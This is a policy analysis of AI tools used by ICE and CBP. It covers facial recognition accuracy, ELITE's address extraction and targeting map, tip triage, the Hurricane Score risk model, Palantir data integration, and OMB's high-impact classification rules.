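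The calculation counts images rather than people. If the 1.2 billion images belonged to the 270 million people in IDENT, each person would have between four and five pictures on average, though the two figures may well describe different collections. Pictures of the same person resemble each other, so false matches cluster, and the 12 in the table might be pictures of only three people. An officer would then see fewer wrong names than the table suggests. But four matching pictures of the same wrong person could look like strong confirmation, even though they all reflect a single chance resemblance.

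A scan may also search far fewer than 1.2 billion pictures. That figure covers several databases, and Just Futures Law could not establish which of them the app can search for faces and which only supply information about a person after a match. A search limited to the hotlist would cover even fewer pictures. ICE's entry omits the number of pictures searched, and outsiders can't calculate the risk of a false match without that number and the threshold.

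DHS may be moving towards larger searches. In February 2026, WIRED reported on a plan for a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans across the department's enforcement agencies, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. DHS would first have to make old records compatible, perhaps by rebuilding their templates with a new algorithm.

### What NIST's tests show

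NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, using photographs that the companies have not seen. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that, in results from July 2024, one of NEC's algorithms missed only 0.15% of the people who were in the database. At the threshold used, one search in 1,000 for somebody who was not in the database returned a false candidate, a false positive rate of 0.001.

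These are very good numbers, but even a small error rate adds up over many scans. If half of Mobile Fortify's 200,000 scans had been of people with no photo in the database (the real share is unknown), the same false positive rate would have produced about 100 false candidates. The rate could be quite different on the street, where the photographs are worse and the database is not the one tested.

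NEC scored highly again in March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The article gives exact figures for another company, Keyless, whose algorithm came 11th in a test that compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. The algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches in investigation mode, where every search returns a candidate. That percentage covers only people who were in the database, so it doesn't show how often the software would give another person's name for someone who wasn't in it.

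The leading companies keep overtaking each other. In August 2026, NEC's rival IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round of the same NIST test. Mobile Fortify's accuracy depends on which version of NEC's software CBP runs, but ICE's entry lists only the company.

Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show how much the algorithm version can matter. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave the pair a score that photographs of two different people would reach in about one in 500 comparisons, which is too weak for a match. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025, by IDEMIA and Paravision, gave scores that photographs of different people would reach less than once in two million comparisons.

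The best current software can also identify people from poor photos. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people, then searched it with other photos of himself, using ten algorithms. The algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search photo was in shadow or showed his head turned 90 degrees, though most or all of them failed on a few pictures. Grother concludes that face search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the photo has limited quality problems, and the database contains a picture of the person that is not too old.

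The last condition is the difficult one for street use, because an officer doesn't know whether a stranger is in the database. Grother shows that when the head turns away from the camera, false matches rise as well as missed ones. Very low resolution has a similar effect. In one example, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score with a picture of a different person.

An officer standing a metre away with a modern phone will get a far better picture than that. The risk is greater for a face across the street or behind a car window. Border photographs have a milder form of the same problem. Stanley quotes a NIST study which found that travellers often look away from the camera, contrast and resolution can be poor, and other people may be in the background.

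Error rates also differ between groups. Grother reports results for an Innovatrics algorithm that compared pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 at the same threshold. It falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Mexico about once in 2,600, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. NEC's software may have higher or lower rates. But DHS has photographs of many immigrants and visitors, so a search for a Mexican-born man is likely to include many comparisons with other Mexican-born men.

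In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that Black migrants are also more exposed to the technology, and accuse agents of racial profiling during the Minneapolis operation. The two effects multiply, so a group with three times the error rate and twice as many scans per person would suffer six times as many errors per person. For the gap in accuracy, Gurmu and colleagues link to a well-known study of software that guesses a person's sex from a face. Grother's figures are more direct evidence because they come from software that compares faces.

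### Known errors and the dispute over "definitive" matches

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that Mobile Fortify returned two different names for a woman during an immigration raid, both wrong.

A federal court opinion of 27 February 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, describes what appears to be the same incident. An officer photographed the woman, whom the court calls M-J-M-A-, and the app returned only a "similar person". The officer "wasn’t sure if it was her or not", and a search with a second image returned somebody else. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai observed that image searches could not definitively establish who she was and that only fingerprinting could.

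According to 404 Media, officers had already detained the woman when they scanned her, so the wrong names may not have caused her detention. The case still shows that the app can return a wrong candidate under ordinary working conditions, and that a second photo can expose the problem. With only the first photo, the officer would have had no conflicting result to raise doubts.

Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that ICE had detained other people whom facial recognition had wrongly identified. A handful of cases can't establish an error rate. There are probably more cases than the known ones, because the person being scanned may never learn which name came up on the officer's phone.

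The harm an error does depends on how officers treat a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they also told lawmakers that an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicates otherwise.

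This account is second-hand and conflicts with ICE's inventory entry, which mentions only possible matches. It also conflicts with a 2023 DHS directive, since removed from the department's website, that did not allow a face match to be the sole basis for enforcement. However, Biometric Update cites reports of agents treating a match as definitive even though the person had documents proving citizenship. So some officers seem to work the way Thompson describes, whether or not ICE has made it a general rule.

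Such a rule would be hard to defend on technical grounds. A similarity score is not evidence of where somebody was born, and the app gives citizenship status only as "possible". An officer might still reasonably want to check a birth certificate, because it can be forged or belong to somebody else.

In its inventory entry, ICE justifies the app by its speed, saying that officers in the field often have little information and would otherwise have to consult several separate systems. ICE says the app also helps with investigations and protecting victims. A quick, accurate check could also benefit a citizen or legal resident, who might be free to go after a minute instead of being taken to an ICE office for fingerprinting. The entry gives no figures for time saved or wrongful detentions avoided, so the size of any such benefit is unknown.

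Critics reply that an easy check encourages officers to stop more people. Stanley asks whether officers use the app only to confirm the identity of people they were already looking for, or also on anyone who looks foreign to them. An officer looking for a particular person has a name and other details to compare with the result. If the officer scans a stranger, a false match is much harder to notice, and the search itself may provide the reason for an arrest.

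### Versions for local police

ICE can delegate some of its powers to state and local police under 287(g) agreements, named after a section of immigration law. According to Stanley, around 150 agencies participated at the end of the Biden administration and more than 1,000 in 2025. In June 2026, 404 Media put the number at 1,220. NPR gave about 1,300 for the Task Force Model alone, the branch of the programme in which police make immigration arrests during their routine duties.

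In the autumn of 2025, CBP released Mobile Identify, a face-scanning app for these officers, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. The app soon disappeared from Google's app store. CBP made it available until December 2025, according to *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, a fact sheet from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats on a bill to restrict both apps.

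Another privacy threshold analysis, which 404 Media obtained from CBP, describes the ICE Task Force Module. This app compares a face with more than 250 million records from DHS and the State Department. It then gives the local officer either an instruction to "not detain or arrest under ICE jurisdiction" or a reference code that the officer can use to get more information from ICE. The 15-year retention rule applies here too, and ICE acknowledges that officers may photograph US citizens.

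The Task Force Module may be an existing app under another name. 404 Media thinks it is Mobile Identify, while the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a Biometric Update report that it is probably Mobile Fortify. Mobile Identify seems more likely because, like the module, it displayed instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go, whereas Mobile Fortify displays biographic details.

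It is also uncertain how many police officers have the app, if any. The threshold analysis gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, which NPR took as a sign that police were already using it, but 404 Media wrote that it was unclear when or whether ICE would roll it out. DHS did not answer 404 Media's questions and declined to give NPR details of how the app works. It told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that it wants its local partners to have the tools they need.

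The two-answer design helps protect privacy, since a local officer can't see the person's immigration file. But it also removes a safeguard. The officer in Oregon could see that the app had found only a "similar person" and had doubts. A local officer who receives only a reference code can't compare the candidate's photo with the person in front of them, so any check has to come from ICE.

Garvie told NPR it was unclear whether police need some suspicion and an existing stop before they scan a face, or may photograph passers-by to look for people in the country unlawfully. It is also unclear how ICE would train these officers, or whether a person could challenge a false match. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that extending the technology to local police would magnify its problems. One scan a day by each of the roughly 1,300 agencies would add up to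 about 475,000 a year, more than twice the total that conference attendees reported for Mobile Fortify.

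## What ICE's other AI tools do

Officers use Mobile Fortify when they already have someone to photograph. ICE uses other AI tools earlier in its work, to decide where officers should go, which tips staff should read first and how closely to supervise people awaiting decisions in their immigration cases. Of these, the tool most closely tied to arrests is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir supplies to ICE's deportation branch.

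### ELITE

DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, makes ELITE sound like a clerical aid. Rap sheets (records of a person's arrests and convictions) and warrants contain addresses, but often in messy text that a computer can't easily sort. A large language model extracts the address and puts it into a standard form. ELITE then adds it to a lead, which is a record about someone ICE may want to arrest. Deportation officers review the leads and share the ones they judge worth acting on with other offices. ICE has used the tool since 7 June 2025. The language models are commercial products that ICE did not train on its own records.

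Suppose a police record reads "arr. 200 Main St, res. w/ sister 14 Elm #3B, prev. Salem" (an invented example). A simple program that looks for a number followed by a street name would find both addresses but couldn't tell which was the man's home. A language model can usually work out that the police arrested him on Main Street and that he lived with his sister on Elm Street, which is a good reason to use one here. But it will sometimes choose the wrong address, and it can't tell from an old rap sheet whether he has since moved.

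The leaked user guide describes a much larger product. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which first reported on the guide, the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets and brings up a dossier on each person. The dossier includes a name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. ELITE also gives each address a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to be there now. Officers can select one person, or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood and get a list of the potential targets inside it, which they can filter by criminal history, for example.

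An ICE officer has confirmed under oath that the map exists and explained how officers use it. The officer, identified in court records only as JB, works in a unit that looks for fugitives and testified in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* gives part of the transcript. JB called the app "kind of like Google Maps" and said that officers go where pins are dense and would not bother with a house that had one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there.

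This preference follows from simple arithmetic. If $p_i$ is the chance of finding person $i$ at the listed address, the number of people officers can expect to find in an area is

$$E = \sum_i p_i.$$

On average, officers would find 0.1 people at the lone house and 6 at an apartment complex with 12 pins at 50% each, although they would not know in advance which of the 12 would be there. A map like this can therefore be quite useful for choosing a place even when it poorly predicts whether a particular person is there.

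The calculation works only if the scores match the actual probabilities. ICE could test this by taking all the addresses that scored about 80 and checking whether the person was there about 80% of the time. The inventory entry reports no such test and doesn't mention the score. The only public evidence on accuracy is testimony that ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" "not accurate", which the Oregon judge highlighted in the February 2026 opinion, according to Biometric Update. That testimony is an impression from field operations in one state, not a measured error rate.

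The same opinion casts doubt on who appears on the map. Officers testified that the map plots people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities. The term could cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens, so a cluster of pins might mark a neighbourhood with many immigrants rather than many people whom ICE can lawfully deport.

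According to 404 Media, ELITE's sources of addresses go beyond law enforcement and include the Department of Health and Human Services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that this department includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Health insurance records could be more current than criminal records, because people have a reason to keep them up to date. Using them this way could also discourage people from enrolling. In the inventory entry, ICE mentions "multiple sources" but names only its own Enforcement Integrated Database.

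The entry and the user guide can both be accurate. OMB's form covers the AI in a system, and a map with pins and filters is ordinary software. If ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses, the entry describes the AI correctly but leaves out most of what makes the product powerful. Whether the confidence score counts as AI depends on how it is calculated. A simple rule, such as adding points for recent records, normally would not count, but a statistical model trained on past arrests would, and the entry would then be incomplete. DHS relied on the narrow description when it ruled that ELITE is not high-impact.

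The two descriptions also give ELITE different purposes. In the entry, ICE says officers will spend less time cleaning up data by hand and get better leads. The user guide, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". JB's account fits neither purpose well. It would make sense for an officer looking for one dangerous person to go to a house with a single pin, and for an officer who needs many arrests to go to the apartment complex. Another agent testified in the Oregon case that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

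Biometric Update offers a legal explanation for the focus on areas. A score such as 70 does not alone give a judge the specific facts needed for a warrant to search a home. ICE makes most of its arrests with administrative warrants, which judges do not issue, and many of its arrests take place in public or semi-public places such as pavements and car parks. Officers who know that a block has many possible targets can wait for people to come out, but they will also meet people who are not on the map. During the Minneapolis operation, Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, said that officers might ask people near a target to validate their identity. Officers might use Mobile Fortify in that situation too.

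### Tip processing

ICE also uses a language model to process tips that members of the public send through a web form. Analysts used to read and sort each tip without help. According to DHS's inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model now adds a short summary, called a BLUF (military shorthand for "bottom line up front"), and suggests a case category from a fixed list that Homeland Security Investigations uses. Palantir supplies this tool too, and ICE has used it since 2 May 2025.

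A long tip about a neighbour's visitors might include one sentence about a child who never leaves the house. A good model would mention the child in its summary and suggest a category for trafficking or exploitation, and an analyst might see the tip within minutes rather than days. ICE says it uses the tool so that staff can get to urgent categories faster. If the model missed the sentence about the child, the tip could sit in a slower queue.

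The fixed list prevents the model from inventing a category, but the model can still choose the wrong one. The summary has no such constraint, so it could leave out a detail or turn a vague suspicion into a confident accusation, and an analyst in a hurry might not notice. Analysts can reduce this risk by reading the full tip.

The model always writes its summary in English, whatever language the tip is in, and an analyst can press a button to translate the full account. Tips in other languages need more care because, until the full account is translated, an analyst who doesn't know the language depends on the model both to translate the tip and to select what matters in it.

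### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score is older than the language models and works quite differently. ICE built it in-house and began using it in February 2019, under the first Trump administration. Hendrix attributes it to the Biden administration, which doesn't fit the entry's date. The score rated people in the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, who live in the community under ICE's supervision, instead of in detention, while their cases proceed.

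When an officer or analyst reviewed a case, they entered details ICE already had about the person and what the person had done in the programme. The model returned a score from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the highest estimated risk of absconding. An officer could then consider the score, along with other factors, when deciding whether to change the person's level of supervision or assigned technology, such as an ankle monitor.

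In DHS's *Hurricane Score*, the inventory entry, ICE calls the model a "quasi-binomial, binary classification" model. "Binary" means that each past case had one of two outcomes: the person absconded or did not. ICE trained the model on closed cases, where it knew the outcome. "Quasi-binomial" refers to a standard statistical method that usually turns a weighted sum $z$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

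The inputs include the person's age and sex. ICE hasn't listed the weights in the entry, so here is a made-up version with three inputs:

$$z = -2 + 0.8m - 0.5y + 0.3u.$$

In this example, $m$ is the number of missed check-ins, $y$ is the number of years in the programme, and $u$ is 1 for anyone under 30 and 0 for everyone else. A risk under 10% gets a score of 1, under 20% gets a 2, under 30% gets a 3, under 50% gets a 4, and 50% or more gets a 5.

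| Person | Age | Missed check-ins | Years in programme | $z$ | Estimated risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0 | 2 | −3.0 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 35 | 2 | 1 | −0.9 | 29% | 3 |
| C | 25 | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 35% | 4 |

B and C have behaved the same way, but C gets a higher score for being younger. The real model may give age and sex more weight than this example does, or hardly any. A statistician would defend including them if they improve the predictions. The objection is that people can't control their age or sex, and an officer who sees only a score of 4 can't tell how much either contributed to it.

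The single-digit score also doesn't show that, at C's estimated risk of 35%, about 65 out of 100 people like C would not abscond. If officers tightened supervision for all 100, most of the people affected would have turned up anyway. ICE acknowledged this kind of error in the entry, saying that an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that are too strict or too lenient. It responded that officers treated the score as one factor among many.

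Training on closed cases can also make a model inaccurate. If officers used to put ankle monitors on the people they distrusted most, and the monitors worked, those people would rarely have absconded. The model might then rate similar people as low-risk even without a monitor. Old cases may also be a poor guide if the programme now includes different kinds of people. An officer's unaided guess can go wrong in the same ways and is harder to test, so neither problem is a reason to prefer it. ICE argued that the score made reviews more consistent, which is plausible because a formula gives the same answer to the same inputs.

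DHS listed the Hurricane Score as retired in its updated inventory of July 2026, after about seven years of use. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop she guessed that "it didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". She added that models that use demographic and behavioural data to predict who will abscond have caused major controversies in other countries. ICE may still be making such predictions, since it could have moved them into a larger platform, as the American Immigration Council says happened with other programmes.

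### Phones, licence plates, interviews and job applications

Less is public about ICE's tool for reviewing data from phones. FedScoop describes it as a way to review mobile device data relevant to investigations, and Biometric Update describes it as mobile device forensics. A phone can hold tens of thousands of messages and pictures, so software that finds the relevant ones would be useful to investigators. The vendor and start date are unclear. FedScoop's *DHS units to re-up contract with controversial mobile device data extractor* reports that ICE plans to spend up to $100 million over five years on products from Cellebrite, a company that makes tools for extracting data from phones. Cellebrite may not supply the AI tool, though, because extracting data and sorting it with AI are separate steps, and ICE could use different companies for each.

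The "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool became operational in September 2025. Such software reads license plates in images and checks them against other records or sightings. MeriTalk reports that DHS says the tool helps investigators find "potentially relevant vehicle movements and patterns that might otherwise be missed". ICE moved the tool back to a pilot in the update posted in July 2026 and gave no reason.

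It isn't clear how this entry relates to a phone app that ICE officers also use. The app lets an officer scan a license plate and immediately see the vehicle's travel history and ownership records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web*. The article also reports more than 4,000 searches labeled with terms such as "immigration" or "ICE" in local police logs in California, Colorado and Illinois. Those searches show that immigration enforcement uses plate data heavily, but not how many of them involved AI or this tool.

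Even an accurate license plate lookup identifies only a vehicle and its registered owner, not who is driving. In the operation in Woodburn, Oregon, that led to the arrest of M-J-M-A-, the woman whom Mobile Fortify failed to identify, agents outside an apartment complex relayed plate numbers at random to a colleague who looked them up. They then saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving.

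ICE has used a real-time translation tool that it developed with Microsoft's Azure cloud service since June 2025, including in immigration interviews. In the 2024 inventory, ICE listed the tool as in development, and DHS had ruled that it did not affect people's rights, apparently in part because ICE would not rely on it alone for vital material. In its analysis of that inventory, Just Security objected that officers would probably use the tool to explain rights and deadlines, and that someone who missed a deadline might lose a right. The current entry is labelled high-impact, which is closer to Just Security's view. There is also a strong case for the tool, because an officer can do more with an imperfect translation than with no interpreter at all.

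The GPT-4 résumé screener started scoring ICE job applicants in January 2026, and DHS had retired it by the time it posted the updated inventory in July. Also in January, NBC News reported that an AI tool had sent new ICE recruits on the wrong training course. According to Gizmodo's summary, the tool classed anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé as an experienced law enforcement officer, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. It assigned them to a shorter programme instead of the eight-week in-person course that covers immigration law and gun handling.

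FedScoop could not confirm whether this was the same tool. It probably wasn't, because a screener that started in January could hardly have misdirected recruits who had already gone through training and reached their offices by the time of NBC's report. Treating every "officer" as a police officer also sounds more like keyword matching than GPT-4, which can normally tell police officers from other officers.

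### The social media tool belongs to CBP

Hendrix lists reviewing social media among ICE's new AI uses, but DHS's inventory lists the tool, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, under CBP. That fits the entry's text, which refers to CBP officers and to travellers who may need further inspection. CBP has used the tool, whose vendor is listed as NexisXplore, since January 2025.

An analyst enters a query about a person or a possible threat. The software searches social media and other public sources, translates text and recognises objects and images, then shows possible matches in one place. The analyst may use these to find the person's other accounts, phone numbers or email addresses, and can check them against government records for "derogatory information", meaning anything that counts against the person. CBP says the results are never the sole basis for a decision.

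The mix-up matters for anyone counting ICE's tools, but ICE does search social media. Its own image search tools look for photographs and profiles online. The two agencies also increasingly share their data, so it matters less than it used to which one holds a piece of information.

### Which tools are new

| Tool | Agency | Vendor | In use since | Status in the update posted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
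| Hurricane Score | ICE | Built in-house | February 2019 | Retired |
| Tip processing | ICE | Palantir | 2 May 2025 | Deployed* |
| Translation | ICE | Microsoft (Azure) | June 2025 | Deployed |
| ELITE | ICE | Palantir | 7 June 2025 | Deployed* |
| Licence plate analysis | ICE | Unclear | September 2025 | Pilot |
| Résumé screener | ICE | OpenAI (GPT-4) | January 2026 | Retired |

*Status in the January inventory; FedScoop reports no change in the update posted in July 2026.

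Most of these tools began in 2025 or later, so late disclosure only partly explains ICE's longer list. But ICE had been using the tip tool for nearly nine months, and ELITE for nearly eight, when DHS first listed them in January 2026. ICE was already using both by the July 2025 revision, which left them out, so readers of that revision could not have learned that ICE was using language models on tips and addresses. DHS may have intended the revision only to update the tools already in the 2024 edition.

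The inventory's dates also apply only to the AI, and the systems around it can be much older. According to FedScoop, Palantir first appeared in a DHS inventory in January 2026, although it had long worked for the department. Biometric Update traces payments under one of Palantir's ICE contracts back to at least January 2023, more than two years earlier than the inventory's dates would suggest.

### Palantir and the shared case data

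That contract, which could be worth nearly $160 million in total, covers the Investigative Case Management system, where ICE keeps and links its case records. Biometric Update lists roughly $122 million in payments and commitments from January 2023 to September 2025. About $81 million of that dates from April 2025 or later, so spending has risen quickly. Part of the money pays for ImmigrationOS, a newer layer on top of the case system. It is meant to track people through the whole immigration process and help ICE set enforcement priorities.

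Biometric Update thinks ELITE belongs to the same family, as the part that officers use in the field, and probably also draws on the Data Analysis System, a database that ICE's deportation branch uses to find people. The inventory entries broadly support this but don't show how the systems connect. Tip processing runs in a system called Case Management & Analytics, and ELITE runs on Palantir's federal cloud service. Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS for contracts, training materials and messages with Palantir that could provide more detail.

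Anthony Kimery of Biometric Update published three relevant reports in October 2026. In *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, Kimery (2026) reports that ICE is building a common layer for data and AI across its enforcement systems, with 12 AI applications already deployed. A product called MuleSoft links data from Homeland Security Investigations, the deportation branch and other agencies. Such software passes requests between databases, so an application can use records from several systems without a separate connection between each pair.

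The most important link for readers of the inventory is between ICE's two branches. Fraud tips go to the branch that investigates crimes, while ELITE serves the branch that deports people. An assurance that only one branch uses a tool means less if the other can see the information it produces. No public evidence shows that tips feed directly into ELITE's map, but a common layer would make that connection much easier to build.

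ICE's data on the subjects of its cases can also feed CBP's screening at the border, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), which cites records from a lawsuit in Maine involving people who observe ICE operations. Someone ICE noticed at a protest could then face more questions when returning from a holiday. The article also reports that Palantir is combining case management, biometrics and analytics in a new "lakehouse", which stores raw files and orderly tables together so that the same software can search both.

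ICE is also moving its visa vetting applications onto Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, according to *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026). It cancelled a plan to let companies compete for that work again. Using one platform should make the data easier to combine. It will also make Palantir harder to replace, since a rival would have to take over many connected systems at once.

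Shared data may prevent a wrongful arrest by showing an officer that a person has become a citizen, or that another office has already closed the case. But sharing can spread errors as easily as correct information. If a language model takes an address from the wrong line of a rap sheet, the mistake could appear on ELITE's map, in a dossier and in another agency's search. An officer who found the address in all three might think it came from three separate sources.

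ICE explains the whole effort as a way to be more efficient. Its chief information officer, Goetz, told MeriTalk that data should be "structured and available for consumption within ICE and across DHS". In GovCIO Media & Research's *ICE Targets Interoperable Data Platform Within Five Years*, Goetz says some offices have very small budgets and need help making their data usable by others, and that ICE wants to automate as many business functions as possible. One tool already helps auditors at Homeland Security Investigations move handwritten case information into digital systems, where other software can use it.

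Goetz also told MeriTalk that "the things that I don't know" keep him up at night, and that ICE was writing a policy to make every office register its applications. His comments suggest that ICE's headquarters may not have had a complete list of the agency's software to use for the inventory, which is a common problem in large organisations.

ICE is planning an AI assistant called Stella, which it describes as a secure access point to large language models, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*. It is unclear when ICE will deploy it. Stella could soon make ICE's AI tools harder to count. Tip processing and ELITE each have their own inventory entry because ICE set up a language model for one fixed job in each case, but staff could give a general assistant a new job every day.

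## Deciding whether a tool is high-impact

DHS must decide whether its use of each tool in the inventory is high-impact. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires safeguards such as testing, an impact assessment and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. It requires none of these for other uses. DHS labelled Mobile Fortify high-impact but not ELITE, although both can lead officers to an arrest.

### OMB's test, step by step

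An agency starts with the list in M-25-21, where OMB names 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The longest category covers law enforcement and includes identifying criminal suspects, biometric identification, social media monitoring, digital forensics and tracking people's physical location. Others cover risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. A use that isn't on the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

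Under that definition, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" in certain areas and their effect is legally binding, material or otherwise significant. The areas include civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit and government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

Most disputes are about the words "a principal basis", which OMB doesn't define. Just Security takes them to cover any important factor in a decision, even if it isn't the predominant one. The word "a" supports this reading, since a decision can have more than one principal basis. But Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the phrase sets "a pretty high definitional bar".

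OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in one of the listed categories without being a principal basis for the decision. But it tells agencies that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't rule out high-impact status just by pointing to a human reviewer.

The agency must also consider how much the decision affects people. An arrest obviously has a legal effect, but the effect is less clear for software that only changes the order in which staff read their work.

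If the agency concludes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, "an appropriate agency official" must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. OMB doesn't require the officer to approve the finding, but the officer can overrule it at any time and label the use high-impact. OMB also encourages agencies to leave decisions about AI risk to the officials responsible for the programme's results. These officials probably know best how staff use the tool, but they also have the most to lose from extra requirements.

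DHS may go further, because the DHS AI Explorer glossary describes the Chief AI Officer as reviewing every use. The officer can also waive individual safeguards for a tool that remains high-impact. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that a revised DHS directive now lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses.

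### How the Biden-era test differed

The phrase "a principal basis" comes from the Biden administration. In the 2024 memo, Young called AI rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about "a specific individual or entity" that significantly affected rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if an action it produced by itself, or a decision for which it was a principal basis, could significantly affect things such as human life or critical infrastructure.

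The two memos differ more in how an agency gets out of the presumption:

| | Young's memo (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OMB presumes the label if the AI would | "control or significantly influence" a listed activity | be "a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category |
| Who can decide that the label doesn't apply | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official" |
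| Evidence required | A documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request, although a table in the memo calls for annual reports |
| Public explanation | A summary of each decision, with its justification | The same |

The change in the first row affects which tools are presumed high-impact. Under Young's memo, a tool that significantly influenced a listed decision was presumed to affect rights or safety until the Chief AI Officer found otherwise. In M-25-21, OMB applies the principal-basis test to the presumption as well as to the definition. Under a literal reading, a tool that fails the test was never presumed high-impact, so the agency wouldn't need to explain why it isn't. DHS doesn't seem to read the memo that way, because it places tools in the presumed category by subject and usually gives a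 reason when it takes one out.

The newer definition is broader in one respect, because it no longer requires a decision about "a specific individual". That could matter for a system that detects people without identifying them.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), its reply to public comments on a draft of Young's memo, explains why OMB uses both a list and a definition. Some commenters had asked for a complete list of risky uses, and others for graded tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB refused both because it thought that no list could cover everything the government does and that the risk of a use depends heavily on context. Other commenters worried about police use of facial recognition, so OMB added one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces to the presumed uses, and M-25-21 keeps it there.

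### Mobile Fortify

That addition describes Mobile Fortify's street scans almost exactly. The app also falls under biometric identification in law enforcement. A match can lead to an arrest, so the effect is significant. Both ICE and CBP list the app as high-impact.

DHS would have had a weak argument for leaving the app out of the high-impact category. It could have said that the app returns only "possible matches" and that officers, who can ask questions or look at documents first, make the decision. DHS has used much the same reasoning to take other tools out of the category. But ICE justifies the app by saying that officers in the field often have little information, and if they have little else to go on, the match must be a principal basis for what they do next.

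By calling Mobile Fortify high-impact, DHS accepted that a tool's output can be a principal basis for a decision even when an officer decides whether to make the arrest. DHS also labeled the Hurricane Score high-impact, although ICE said officers treated it as one factor among many.

### ELITE

DHS labels ELITE "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". In its written justification, DHS says that the AI's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers "review and validate" them before deciding what to do. It also says that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation, in which people also check the source of the AI's output.

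The memo gives DHS some support because OMB applies its requirements only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. ELITE's map may therefore be outside the test, which leaves only the extracted addresses. If a clerk had typed out those addresses instead, the principal basis for an arrest would be the police record, not the clerk's typing.

But a clerk could not have read the records nearly as fast as the model. If nobody would otherwise have extracted an address, the model has added a place for officers to go. The officer known as JB testified that officers choose areas where pins are dense, so the extracted addresses can affect which neighbourhood they visit.

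The justification also describes the output more narrowly than the rest of the entry does, claiming that it is limited to addresses. In the outputs field, DHS lists "enriched leads" that include the extracted addresses, and it says officers decide which leads are actionable. A lead about a person is closer to an arrest than an address alone is. If AI also produces ELITE's confidence score, the claim in the justification is wrong.

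How officers "validate" an address also matters. Comparing it with the original rap sheet would show whether the model had copied the wrong line, but not whether the person had moved. To check that, an officer needs a recent record from another source or has to visit the address. In the Oregon case, testimony described ELITE's leads as generally inaccurate. If officers learned this by visiting the addresses, they had already taken the action that validation was supposed to inform.

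DHS's reasoning is plausible for the narrow task of extracting addresses, provided that officers actually check them before going out. DHS doesn't say in the entry how many addresses officers reject, and it doesn't explain why the effect of the combined product shouldn't count.

### CBP's surveillance towers

CBP's autonomous surveillance towers, made by the defence company Anduril, scan the border with cameras. The software looks for "items of interest" such as people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether each is a person, and alerts Border Patrol agents. DHS decided that the towers are not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item", according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026).

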